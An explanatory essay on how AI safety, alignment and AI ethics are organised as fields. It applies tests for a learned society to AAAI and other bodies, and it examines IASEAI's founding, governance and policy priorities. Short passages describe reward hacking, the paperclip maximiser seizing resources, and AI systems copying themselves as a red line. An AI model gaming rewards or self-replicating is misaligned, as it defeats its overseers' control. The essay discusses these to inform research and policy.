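# Professional associations for AI safety, and why AI alignment has no learned society

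## AI safety, alignment and AI ethics, and where their researchers work

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of control. AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good. AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. The subjects overlap a good deal, but their researchers come from two communities, one for safety, which includes most alignment researchers, and one for ethics. These have different founders, habits and places to publish. Unlike most established sciences, alignment has no learned society, meaning a body of individual members that runs the field's meetings and journals and speaks for it.

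### What each field studies

A typical alignment problem is how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, which works because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. As systems improve, judging their answers also becomes too hard. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes one proposed remedy, debate, and a way to test it. In a debate, the system gives an answer and then defends it against challenges from a second system, often a copy of itself. Even if the supervisor cannot assess the answer directly, she may be able to tell which system won the argument. To test such a method, researchers can pick a subject in which the system knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert. The supervisor applies the method, and the expert marks the result. The researchers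 hope that methods that succeed there will also work in subjects where no expert exists.

Safety includes that problem and also some in which the system's obedience is no help. One arises with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities removing knowledge useful for biological weapons so thoroughly that a malicious user cannot train it back in. This research agenda came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and its lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. So far, methods for making a model "unlearn" a subject have not resisted tampering well. Better obedience to users would not solve this problem, because a model that helps a terrorist may be following its user's intentions perfectly.

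One question in AI ethics is what explanation a bank owes an applicant when its scoring program rejects her for a loan, and whether she must be able to use that explanation to contest the decision. Researchers on "algorithmic recourse" often answer with a counterfactual, for example that the program would have approved the loan if her income had been a certain amount higher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such work need not aim at reducing future harm. It gives the applicant some understanding of what happened to her, and possibly a way to challenge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2020 survey, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, uses a stricter test, counting something as a problem in AI ethics only if we do not readily know the right thing to do. By that test, whether job losses from AI are permissible is an ethical problem, but the losses themselves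 are not.

### Which field contains which

The word "alignment" has several definitions, not all of them compatible. A common one, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, requires an AI's goals, values and behaviours to be consistent with those that its creators or operators intend. But scientists cannot yet say what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much current research uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that these humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Whose intentions count matters because a system faithful to its developer can work against the people it is used on.

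Alignment usually counts as a part of AI safety, alongside evaluating dangerous capabilities, monitoring systems in use and preparing society for failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* rejects this classification on engineering grounds.

The argument in that 2026 paper starts from a distinction between a system requirement, which states what a system is supposed to do, and a safety requirement, which states what harm it must not cause. Measures of alignment belong with the system requirements. An AI system can do what its makers intend and still hurt people, and a company that treats this kind of success as proof of safety avoids the harder work. It seems right that an aligned system need not be safe. But the argument is a weaker reason to exclude alignment research from safety research, because people who try to keep a very capable system to its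 intended purpose mostly do so to prevent harm.

The scope of AI safety is harder to settle. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They contrast it with two other conceptions. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field mainly to catastrophes from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats the field as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes work that uses other methods, including the philosophical arguments that started the field. They argue that many safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but speak and act as if the catastrophic one were true.

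Their evidence is largely definitions and mission statements, which show how people describe the field more than what work they do. Several of the statements also date from 2020 to 2022, and the documents from 2026 cover a wider range of harms. The *Singapore Consensus* covers sexual images made without consent and suicides in which chatbots played a part, as well as loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues include effects on the labour market. The view of AI safety as concerned with catastrophic risk has probably become somewhat less common, at least in documents written for governments.

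Definitions of AI safety differ on whether it covers deliberate attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm and distinguishes it from security, whereas Bengio and colleagues call a system safe only if it is unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse. The choice of word can also have political significance. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would not address algorithmic bias.

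Even the broadest definition of AI safety does not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude from it questions about power and legitimacy, justice for people whom a system has harmed, transparency as a value in itself, and the use of AI to help people flourish. Safety researchers mostly assume that some outcome is harmful and that somebody can measure it, and a fair amount of work in ethics consists of disputing one of these assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as one topic in AI ethics, alongside privacy, bias and employment, so a philosopher could classify much of safety as ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use "alignment" for the whole field, with safety and ethics as its two tracks. It is least confusing to treat alignment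 as part of safety, and safety and ethics as overlapping fields, neither of which contains the other, while acknowledging that the outer limit of safety is unsettled.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that disciplinary boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they collaborate with, how they judge one another's work and whom governments treat as experts. The effects grow stronger as journals, conferences, funding bodies and departments form along these boundaries.

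### Separate origins

The safety community began largely outside university computer science. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and wrote about the danger of AI that improves itself. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach, including people, into material for them. It illustrates a general worry that a capable agent whose goals differ even innocently from ours has a reason to take what we need, because resources are useful for almost any goal.

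Such arguments became a technical programme in the middle of the 2010s. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, with five problems that a machine learning researcher could start on:

- avoiding harmful side effects of pursuing a goal
- preventing "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task
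- supervising systems when human judgement is scarce or expensive
- letting a system explore without doing damage
- keeping it reliable when conditions differ from those of its training

Roytburg and Miller connect these to the older worries, the side effects to Bostrom's paperclips and the supervision problem to the oversight of superintelligence.

The community also had a moral outlook and, later, money. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of effort, and many of its members came to rank human extinction among the most important problems. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that people drawn by these ideas merged into a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied these in web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.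 Most academics long kept their distance. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they regarded the subject as "very fringe". That has changed quickly. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

AI ethics started from systems already in use. The Stanford survey gives the examples of face recognition that lets the authorities or a company profile people, social media data used to target voters in the Cambridge Analytica affair, and automated decisions that the people affected cannot understand. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to applied ethics, critical theory and science and technology studies, the social science of how technology and society shape each other. Its researchers organised much of their work around fairness, accountability and transparency.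 The work on accountability extends into law, because someone has to determine who is responsible when a system does harm.

The two communities therefore tend to diagnose the same failure differently. Safety researchers often look for an objective that the designers specified badly, while ethics researchers are more likely to find old inequalities in the data and in the institution that bought the system, and to ask whose values the objective represented. Safety researchers favor technical remedies, while ethics researchers favor regulation, institutional reform and the participation of affected people. Their work still overlaps in places. For example, interpretability research in safety and transparency research in ethics both deal with models whose inner workings are opaque.

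### Where the researchers work

Safety research has been moving out of universities to AI companies and non-profits. Transformer gives cost as one reason. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and many researchers feel they need to work at a company to study the best systems. Non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates advanced models, offer more independence. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so these organisations rely heavily on donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had by Transformer's count given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, some of them in universities. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's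 main funder, though the article is critical of this circle of donors and researchers.

Governments began employing AI safety researchers in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to evaluate advanced models. Japan, South Korea, Canada and others followed, and Australia announced its own institute in November 2025. Some of the names no longer include the word "safety". The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and took another name without the word in October 2026. In December 2025 the institutes' international network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

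In the *Singapore Consensus*, Casper and Mindermann list more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who show the mix of employers in AI safety as of mid-2026. They include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, of non-profits such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, of universities from Oxford to Tsinghua, and of the British, Korean and Japanese government institutes. The list covers people at a meeting that Singapore organised, many of them Singaporean, so it cannot be used to estimate each kind of employer's share of the field, but it shows that researchers work for several kinds. Ethics researchers also have independent institutes, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute, but their field probably relies more on universities because its roots are in philosophy, law and social science.

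### Where the research appears

Computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences, where other fields would use journals. Safety and ethics researchers both publish at the large conferences on machine learning, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and on language processing, such as ACL. There are also specialised conferences for ethics, including FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), while SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning) is closer to safety.

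Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve such venues from 2020 to 2025. Of 102,329 papers they classed 6,442, about 6 per cent, as safety or ethics research:

| Kind of paper | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Mixed | 609 | 9.5% |

At conferences, the AI safety and AI ethics communities are about the same size, and most co-authorships stay within one or the other. The count does not include preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, or the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML. Leaving out preprints probably misses more safety work than ethics work. Machine learning researchers of every kind post to the preprint server arXiv, but some alignment researchers publish first or mainly on the discussion forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and some of their writing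 never becomes a conference paper.

Alignment researchers have employers, donors, forums and room at conferences run by others, but no learned society of their own. The nearest body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), incorporated in November 2024, serves both safety and ethics. The remaining questions are why alignment researchers have not formed their own society, and whether a combined association helps alignment or blurs its identity as a discipline.

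## What a learned society is, and how it differs from other membership bodies

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of a learned society. In *Beyond borders*, Late, Guns and colleagues (2024) surveyed 194 societies in the humanities and social sciences across eight European countries. They describe a learned society as an association of scholars, professionals and interested citizens that exists to advance and spread research-based knowledge in some field. They use the term broadly, to include bodies that promote scientists' professional interests and bodies that bring science to the public. Learned societies call themselves associations, academies and institutes, but so do groups of companies and practitioners, so IASEAI's name alone does not show what kind of body it is.

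A loose definition suits a survey of societies, because leaving out a real society is a worse error than including a doubtful one. Deciding whether alignment has a learned society requires a stricter definition.

### Six tests

Three tests define a learned society, and a body that fails any of them is something else:

- membership: individuals join, and they join because of what they study
- election: the members elect the people who govern the body
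- purpose: the body exists mainly to advance a branch of knowledge

Three more describe what learned societies typically do, though a society can fail one of these and still be a learned society:

- meeting or journal: it runs a main conference or publishes a main journal for its field
- honours: it recognises merit through fellowships or prizes
- income: it lives mainly on dues, meetings and publications

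Most of the societies that Late and colleagues surveyed would pass the membership and purpose tests. About 63 per cent had only individual members, and another 34 per cent had both individuals and organisations. Two had only organisations as members, and four had no members. Promoting a particular discipline was a goal for 79 per cent. About a third wanted to develop a profession, and 14 per cent combined that with promoting a discipline. Because a society can have both goals, the purpose test is based on its main purpose.

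The survey also suggests why the definition of a learned society should not require a meeting or journal. Nearly all the societies organised events, but only 119 of the 194 had held an open conference in the year before, and only 105 had published a peer-reviewed journal. Membership fees were the most common source of income, with government subsidies and grants also important. Most of the societies were small, with a median budget of €20,000 a year and a median membership of 200, and in almost half of them volunteers did at least nine-tenths of the work. These figures show that a learned society can be small and run mostly by volunteers, but they are a poor guide to the size or wealth of a society in computer science, because societies in the fields surveyed often publish in national languages for a local readership, and 41 per cent of the responses came from Finland.

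The election test is the most open to dispute. Late and colleagues give no figures on elections, and a body can advance knowledge without holding them. The test is included because a learned society also speaks for its field. A board that picks its own successors may be expert and well-meaning, but it has no mandate to speak for researchers. Someone who rejects this reasoning will count more bodies as learned societies, perhaps including the foundation that runs the NeurIPS conference.

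### A body that passes all six

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the obvious body to apply the tests to, since it covers AI research in general and publishes its rules. It was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and describes itself as a scientific society.

AAAI admits anyone with an interest in AI research and development, and applicants need no degree, publication or sponsor. Membership costs $135 a year, or $50 for full-time students and retired people, and members in selected developing countries pay $20 or less. Libraries can also buy what is listed as a membership for $275, but the bylaws provide for only two classes of member, Regular and Student, and describe both as persons. AAAI therefore passes the membership test, although it relies on applicants to judge whether they belong to the field. In some older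 academies, existing fellows elect new ones instead. Either arrangement can meet the test, which concerns why people join rather than how hard it is to get in.

AAAI's bylaws give each Regular member one vote and Student members none. Voting members elect twelve councillors, four each year for three-year terms. They also elect a president-elect, who serves two years in that post, two as president and two as past president. The president chooses the secretary-treasurer, subject to the council's approval. The chairs of six committees also sit on the council, but they can vote only if they hold another seat that carries a vote.

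AAAI's members have less control over who stands for office. A nominating committee, made up of the past president and the councillors whose terms are about to end, draws up the list of candidates. It may nominate only one person for president-elect. Members can add candidates for the council by petition, if 5 per cent of the voting power or 500 members sign, and they can write in names on the ballot. Intellispect, a website that republishes American charities' tax filings, gives AAAI's membership at the end of 2023 as 6,422, including students, so 5 per cent would have been about 320 signatures at most. Collecting that many would be hard for an outsider, but not prohibitively so. AAAI passes because its members still make the final choice, though its leaders have a good deal of influence over who succeeds them.

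In 2022 AAAI announced the election of Stephen Smith, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as president-elect. AAAI's website now lists Smith as president and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford as president-elect. Of the twelve elected councillors, ten work at universities and two at IBM. The two at IBM hold their seats as individuals and would keep them if they changed jobs, whereas a company that belongs to a trade association can choose anyone to represent it.

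The bylaws of AAAI commit it to promoting research in AI and its responsible use. Its current mission statement puts more emphasis on responsible use, with the aim of advancing "safe and responsible AI to benefit society." AAAI still mainly organises conferences and symposia, publishes proceedings and a quarterly magazine, and awards grants and scholarships, so it does not appear to be becoming an advocacy group. As an American charity, it cannot legally make lobbying a substantial part of its work.

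AAAI's main conference in 2026, which had a special track on alignment, drew nearly 29,000 submissions to its main technical programme from more than 75,000 authors. That is nearly twelve times the association's membership at the end of 2023. Evidently, most AI researchers who want what AAAI offers can get it without joining. Many of them live in China, where about 20,000 of the submissions came from. AAAI is a learned society on any reasonable definition, but it represents the field as a whole only weakly.

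AAAI passes the test on honours. It awards many prizes, and a committee of earlier Fellows, led by the past president, selects new Fellows. It also passes on income. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Association For The Advancement Of Artificial Intelligence*, it took in $5.07 million in 2024, 90.1 per cent from its programmes and 9.3 per cent from investments. It reported no donations that year. In filings from 2011 to 2021, AAAI listed between a fifth and a half of its revenue as contributions, though some of the change may be bookkeeping, because the American tax form allows members' dues to be reported as either contributions or programme income. Dues cannot make up most of the programme income. If all 6,422 members had paid $135 in 2023, the total would have been about $867,000, a little over a fifth of that year's revenue. Meetings probably bring in most of the rest. The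 councillors and officers are unpaid, and a small staff runs the office.

### Professional associations

Like a learned society, a professional association has individual members, who often elect its leaders. But its members share an occupation, and they may not study anything. The association's job is to set standards of entry, competence or conduct for that occupation, which gives it reasons to keep people out that don't apply to a learned society.

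The International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC, from its French name) is a clear example. It dates from 1953 and has about 3,000 members. AIIC's *Active Members* requires an applicant to have worked at least 150 days as a conference interpreter, including 50 in each pair of languages for which she applies. She also needs at least three sponsors who work in the relevant languages and have been active members for at least five years, two of them from her own region. A committee reviews applications twice a year and publishes the names of successful candidates. Members then have 60 days to challenge an admission, usually on grounds of professional standards or ethics. The committee can waive some conditions, for instance when no suitable sponsor exists for a rare language, but it does not waive sponsorship altogether.

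Members' obligations continue after admission. AIIC's *Want to join us?* explains that members undertake to follow a code of ethics, in which confidentiality is fundamental, and a set of professional standards. A committee hears complaints about breaches, and AIIC's *Disciplinary and Disputes Committee* confirms that members of the public can file them. AAAI's council can also expel a member, by a two-thirds vote after a hearing. But AAAI's bylaws don't specify how members should do research, and complaining to AAAI wouldn't help a client who had hired a bad AI researcher.

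AIIC passes the election test because its active members vote on its direction. It fails the membership and purpose tests because people join as interpreters, to uphold and defend interpreting as an occupation. A linguist who studies interpreting but has worked fewer than 150 days as an interpreter cannot become an active member. AIIC also negotiates working conditions with bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union, including for freelance interpreters who are not members.

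### How occupations become professions

Sociologists have a standard account of where professional associations come from. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, examined the history of eighteen occupations, ranging from law and medicine to funeral directing, and found that the established professions had mostly developed in the same order:

1. People start to do the work full time, having come to it from other occupations.
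2. They set up a training school. If it does not begin inside a university, it seeks contact with one before long, and standard courses and degrees follow.
3. They form a professional association, which argues over what the core tasks of the occupation are, tries to raise the quality of recruits and often changes the occupation's name.
4. They campaign for legal protection, such as a licence to practise or a reserved title.
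5. They adopt a formal code of ethics, with rules meant to exclude unqualified and unscrupulous practitioners and to protect clients.

Occupations typically follow this order, but newer and marginal ones may depart from it, which Wilensky attributed to the struggles for power and status found in any line of work. For instance, people in an occupation who want recognition quickly may write a code of ethics long before they have much of a body of knowledge.

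Wilensky's main conclusion was that very few occupations would ever reach the authority of the established professions, partly because of the kind of knowledge they have. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (Wilensky, 1980), a short look back at the article, he called this its most original theme and was surprised that people had cited other parts far more. If an occupation's knowledge is too general and vague, laymen feel they have it already. If it is too narrow and specific, it can be reduced to a routine and taught to anyone. A profession needs something in between, learned partly from books and partly by working under supervision. He expected the typical occupational association of the future to be a hybrid, neither a trade union nor a professional association in the old sense. He was also astonished by how many leaders of associations wrote to ask him how to achieve professional status,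 and he declined to help them.

Wilensky's five steps describe how an occupation gains control over a kind of work, not how a learned society normally develops. That control matters most where clients cannot judge the work for themselves. A learned society needs none of this. People who study beetles or Byzantine coins can form one without a licence, a training school or clients, and many of its members will be amateurs. The lack of a licence or binding code among alignment researchers is therefore weak evidence about whether they could have a learned society. Wilensky's sequence is more useful for some of the newer occupations around AI, such as auditing.

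### Hard cases from AI

The Partnership on AI has academics among its participants and publishes research, but its members are organisations. It therefore fails the membership test, and it has no electorate of individual researchers. Amazon, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that launched it in September 2016, and by 2024 it had 126 partners in 16 countries, drawn from business, universities and civil society. As of December 2025, its board had a chair from Apple and members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and several universities. Its main purpose is to get these parties to agree on good practice, for example in a 2023 framework for the use of AI-generated media. It passes the purpose test only in part, because its research serves those agreements. One member of this coalition, the digital rights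 group Access Now, resigned in October 2020, complaining that civil society's role was shrinking and that the partnership had not changed the member companies' attitudes. Dissatisfied members of AAAI can vote for different leaders as well as resign.

Only companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models can belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It is an unusual trade association because much of its output is technical. Its staff and member companies write reports on how to evaluate and secure advanced models, the companies use it to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and it has helped to fund outside safety research. By the purpose test alone, the Forum might count as a learned society, but it fails the other two defining tests outright. An alignment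 researcher at Anthropic is not a member of the Forum, has no vote in it and loses any connection with it if she moves to a university. The Forum also has an interest in setting standards that its member companies can accept, which a learned society would not share.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is best described as a coalition of research institutions with close ties to the state, which does some of the work of a government institute. Its English name suggests a society of researchers, but its Chinese name, which describes it as a research network, is more accurate. Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. Those taking part include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research institute under the industry ministry. They present it as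 China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that governments have set up elsewhere. Its purposes include advancing knowledge and representing China in discussions with foreign governments and experts. It fails the membership test, and therefore the election test, because individual researchers take part through their institutions and not as members.

Algorithmic auditors check other organisations' automated systems for bias, errors and breaches of the law. In 2023 a group of them founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors to organise auditing as a profession and promote standards for it. This is very close to what Wilensky described, except that the law came early. New York City had already passed a law in 2021 requiring employers to get an independent bias audit before using automated tools to screen candidates, so auditors had some guaranteed demand before they had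 an association of this kind to lobby for it. Individuals can join the association, but they do so because of the work they do or want to do. It would fail the tests on membership and purpose even if members elected every officer. It is a young professional association, and a fairly weak one so far, since anyone can call herself an algorithmic auditor without its approval.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) shows that a body can pass several of the usual tests for a learned society without being one. It has tens of thousands of individual members, runs large conferences, gives out awards and a fellowship, and supports itself largely through dues, events, training and examinations, so it would pass on meetings, honours and income about as easily as AAAI. But it fails on membership and purpose, because its members are mostly the lawyers, compliance staff and managers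 who handle personal data for organisations, and it exists to develop their profession. In 2024 it added an AI certificate, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. Candidates sit an examination on the relevant laws and standards and on how to manage AI systems from design to use, and holders must keep up their training to retain the title. IAPP is a professional association, although it controls entry through its certificates rather than through membership, which is open to anyone who pays. Wilensky would probably have doubted that an examination without supervised practice could support a strong profession, but it may not need to if employers only want some evidence that an applicant knows the rules.

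The bodies behind the big machine learning conferences are the hardest to classify. The main purpose of the Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation, which runs NeurIPS, is the exchange of research. It holds one of the field's most important meetings, publishes the proceedings and gives prizes for papers, and its money comes largely from registration fees and sponsors. But it has no members. Researchers only register for the conference, and they do not elect the foundation's board, on which former conference organisers are prominent. It is therefore a conference organiser that does much of a learned society's work. The International Machine Learning Society, which runs ICML, is a borderline case. It calls itself a society and has filled some board seats by election, but researchers do little more with it than take part in the conference, and it has nothing like AAAI's dues, magazine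 and local chapters. It could reasonably be called a learned society in which membership involves very little. The success of both bodies shows that a field can have first-rate meetings, with peer review and prizes, even if very few researchers belong to a society.

The table lists who joins each body and which defining test, if any, rules it out as a learned society.

| Body | Who joins | Ruled out by | What it is |
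|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | People interested in AI research | Nothing | Learned society |
| AIIC | Working interpreters | Membership, purpose | Professional association |
| Partnership on AI | Organisations of several kinds | Membership, election | Coalition |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of advanced models | Membership, election | Trade association |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Research institutions | Membership, election | Coalition close to the state |
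| International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | Auditors | Membership, purpose | Professional association |
| IAPP | Privacy and AI governance staff | Membership, purpose | Professional association |
| NeurIPS foundation | Nobody | Membership, election | Conference organiser |
| International Machine Learning Society (ICML) | Conference participants, loosely | Membership, arguably | Borderline learned society |

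## IASEAI as an organisation: founding, members, governance and money

IASEAI has more than 2,000 individual members, which makes it a more serious candidate for a learned society than the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum. But its founders were mainly responding to diplomacy losing momentum, and its work still reflects this.

### From Bletchley Park to incorporation

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. According to CDAC Network, a network of humanitarian organisations that has since joined IASEAI, progress towards cooperation between governments then stalled. In May 2024 a steering committee led by Stuart Russell began work to create "a global civil-society voice for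 safe and ethical AI." The founders incorporated IASEAI as a non-profit in November 2024, and it held its first conference in Paris three months later.

"Civil-society voice" is an odd description of a learned society, because the term usually refers to charities, unions and campaign groups that address governments on behalf of some part of the public. CDAC Network is part of civil society and may have described IASEAI in its own terms, but Russell's account is similar. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises a public question-and-answer session that IASEAI held in January 2026. Russell argued there that most people are worried about superintelligence and about what AI will do to jobs and children, but have no organised way to influence policy. He saw IASEAI's role as giving them one. On that account, IASEAI speaks for the public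 at least as much as for researchers.

### The word "guaranteed"

IASEAI's mission appears in two versions, only one of which mentions a guarantee. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), a notice of a grant to the association, gives the mission as ensuring that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", and shaping policy, promoting research and building a community around this goal. When the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) joined IASEAI that November, it described the mission as ensuring that AI systems "operate safely and ethically, for the benefit of all humanity." Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* also leaves out the guarantee. The Future of Life Institute used "guaranteed" again in July 2026. IASEAI may have dropped the word by then and the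 institute may have copied an old description, or both versions may be in use.

The word was probably deliberate, because guarantees are central to Russell's research. In *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports a talk that Russell gave at Oxford in February 2025 on "provably beneficial AI", meaning systems whose actions people can bound and control by mathematical guarantees. Such a proof needs a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, and a description of the system exact enough to reason about. Large language models have no such description, because developers train them on data and do not understand well how the resulting models work. In the January session Russell compared AI companies to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds sometimes eat the passengers, and the breeders tell the regulator that they can't promise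 anything because they don't know how the birds work. He suggested that training enormous opaque models may be the wrong way to build systems that have to be safe.

Many alignment researchers would disagree. They work on these models, and they look for tests, training methods and monitoring that make failure less likely without ruling it out. A mission that demands guarantees comes close to implying that their work cannot succeed. A learned society can have members on both sides of this dispute, but it can represent them all more easily with the softer wording, which does not take a side.

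It is even less clear what it would mean to guarantee that a system operates ethically. Russell gave the example of life insurance. Some countries let insurers charge men and women of the same age and health different prices, and others do not. One could prove that an insurer's program ignores sex, but not that ignoring sex is fair.

"Guaranteed" can also be read more modestly, to mean roughly what it means for a certified aircraft. Russell wants developers to show before release that a system's risk is below a limit, which he would set according to the harm. He thought it might be tolerable for a system to impersonate a human once a month, but that the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million per year. On this reading, the mission is a demand for regulation and does not commit IASEAI to mathematical proof. It is still very demanding, since nobody can yet measure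 such risks for a large language model.

### Members, affiliates and the Council

People join IASEAI as members and organisations join as affiliates. CDAC Network reported more than 2,000 members in an undated announcement written after the February 2025 conference. If that figure is right, IASEAI quickly grew to about a third of the size of AAAI's membership at the end of 2023. How much that means depends on what members have to pay and do, and neither the affiliates nor the Future of Life Institute mention dues in their descriptions of the association.

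Stellar Moments gives the number of affiliates in January 2026 as 136, "from over 100 countries." The number of countries is hard to believe, since it would mean that hardly any two affiliates shared a country, and it may describe the individual members instead. The affiliates include Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and ICT4Peace, a technology and peace foundation that joined at IASEAI's invitation. The Oxford institute describes IASEAI as bringing together organisations and does not mention individual members, so affiliates may well see it as a coalition.

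IASEAI has a board and a separate Council. According to CDAC Network, the Council develops IASEAI's policies and gives strategic guidance in four areas: community, research, policy and education. For 2026, the Council narrowed about 50 proposals down to a set of goals in each area. It has a committee for community and presumably others for the remaining areas. American law gives the board of a non-profit corporation final responsibility for it, but it is unclear how much IASEAI's board leaves to the Council in practice, for instance when deciding on a public statement.

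Most of the Community Committee members that CDAC Network names come from AI ethics and public-interest work. They include Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance, and Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM and is a former president of AAAI. None of them is known mainly for alignment research. This is weak evidence about the whole Council, because one would expect to find such people on a community committee, and the members of the research committee, if there is one, could be quite different.

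Helen McElhinney, CDAC Network's executive director, also sits on that committee. She chairs a group that works on transparency, and in particular on a right to be told when AI has influenced a decision that affects you. CDAC Network calls this right a foundation of SAFE AI, a framework it is preparing, so for this affiliate at least, IASEAI is a place to develop its own policy work with others.

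### Do members vote?

CDAC Network announced in a single notice that it had become an affiliate and that McElhinney had been "appointed" to the Council. It did not say who appointed her, or whether she sits as an individual or on behalf of her organisation. It is unclear whether she or Rossi would keep her seat after changing jobs, as AAAI's councillors would.

The appointment of IASEAI's first council is weak evidence of how it will choose later ones. A new association has no members yet, or no agreed way to consult them, so somebody has to pick its first council. IASEAI's leaders also seem to regard the present arrangements as temporary. In January 2026 Russell was "President pro tempore" (president for the time being), and Mark Nitzberg, who also directs Russell's centre at Berkeley, was interim executive director. These titles are equally consistent with plans to hold elections and plans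 for the board to appoint permanent successors.

So it is unclear whether members vote for anyone. The affiliates, the Future of Life Institute and Stellar Moments do not mention an election, past or planned, but they had little reason to. The answer should be in IASEAI's bylaws. Until someone reports what they contain, it is unsafe to conclude either that IASEAI is undemocratic or that its leaders have a mandate from its members.

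### Policy work

Of the four areas, policy has the most definite goals. Stellar Moments lists five priorities for 2026:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine or a person
- privacy rules that stop companies from sharing people's conversations with AI or training models on them
- limits on lethal autonomous weapons
- "red lines" for the behaviour of AI systems, such as copying themselves, advising on biological weapons or impersonating people, with proof of compliance before release
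- rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent on them

The list combines standard AI safety subjects, such as self-replication and biological weapons, with privacy and the right to know, on which ethics researchers have worked more. Alignment research bears most directly on the red lines, because a developer who had to prove that a model would never copy itself would need much better methods than anyone has now. Russell reported that companies object to such rules by saying they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk. He replied that this argument would not be well received for nuclear power stations, medicines or aeroplanes. His reply is persuasive if society can do without the product until it is safe, but less so to someone who thinks that delay also does great harm, for example in medicine.

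The proposal on weapons might include a binding principle for members, modelled on the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions. This could make IASEAI more like a professional association, because the rule would govern how members do their jobs. IASEAI would have little power to enforce it. It could presumably expel a member who worked on autonomous weapons, but she would lose very little because she does not need its approval to work in AI. The rule might still matter as a public commitment. IASEAI would also have to decide what counts as taking part in weapons work, since a researcher who makes image recognition more reliable may not know that an army will use it.

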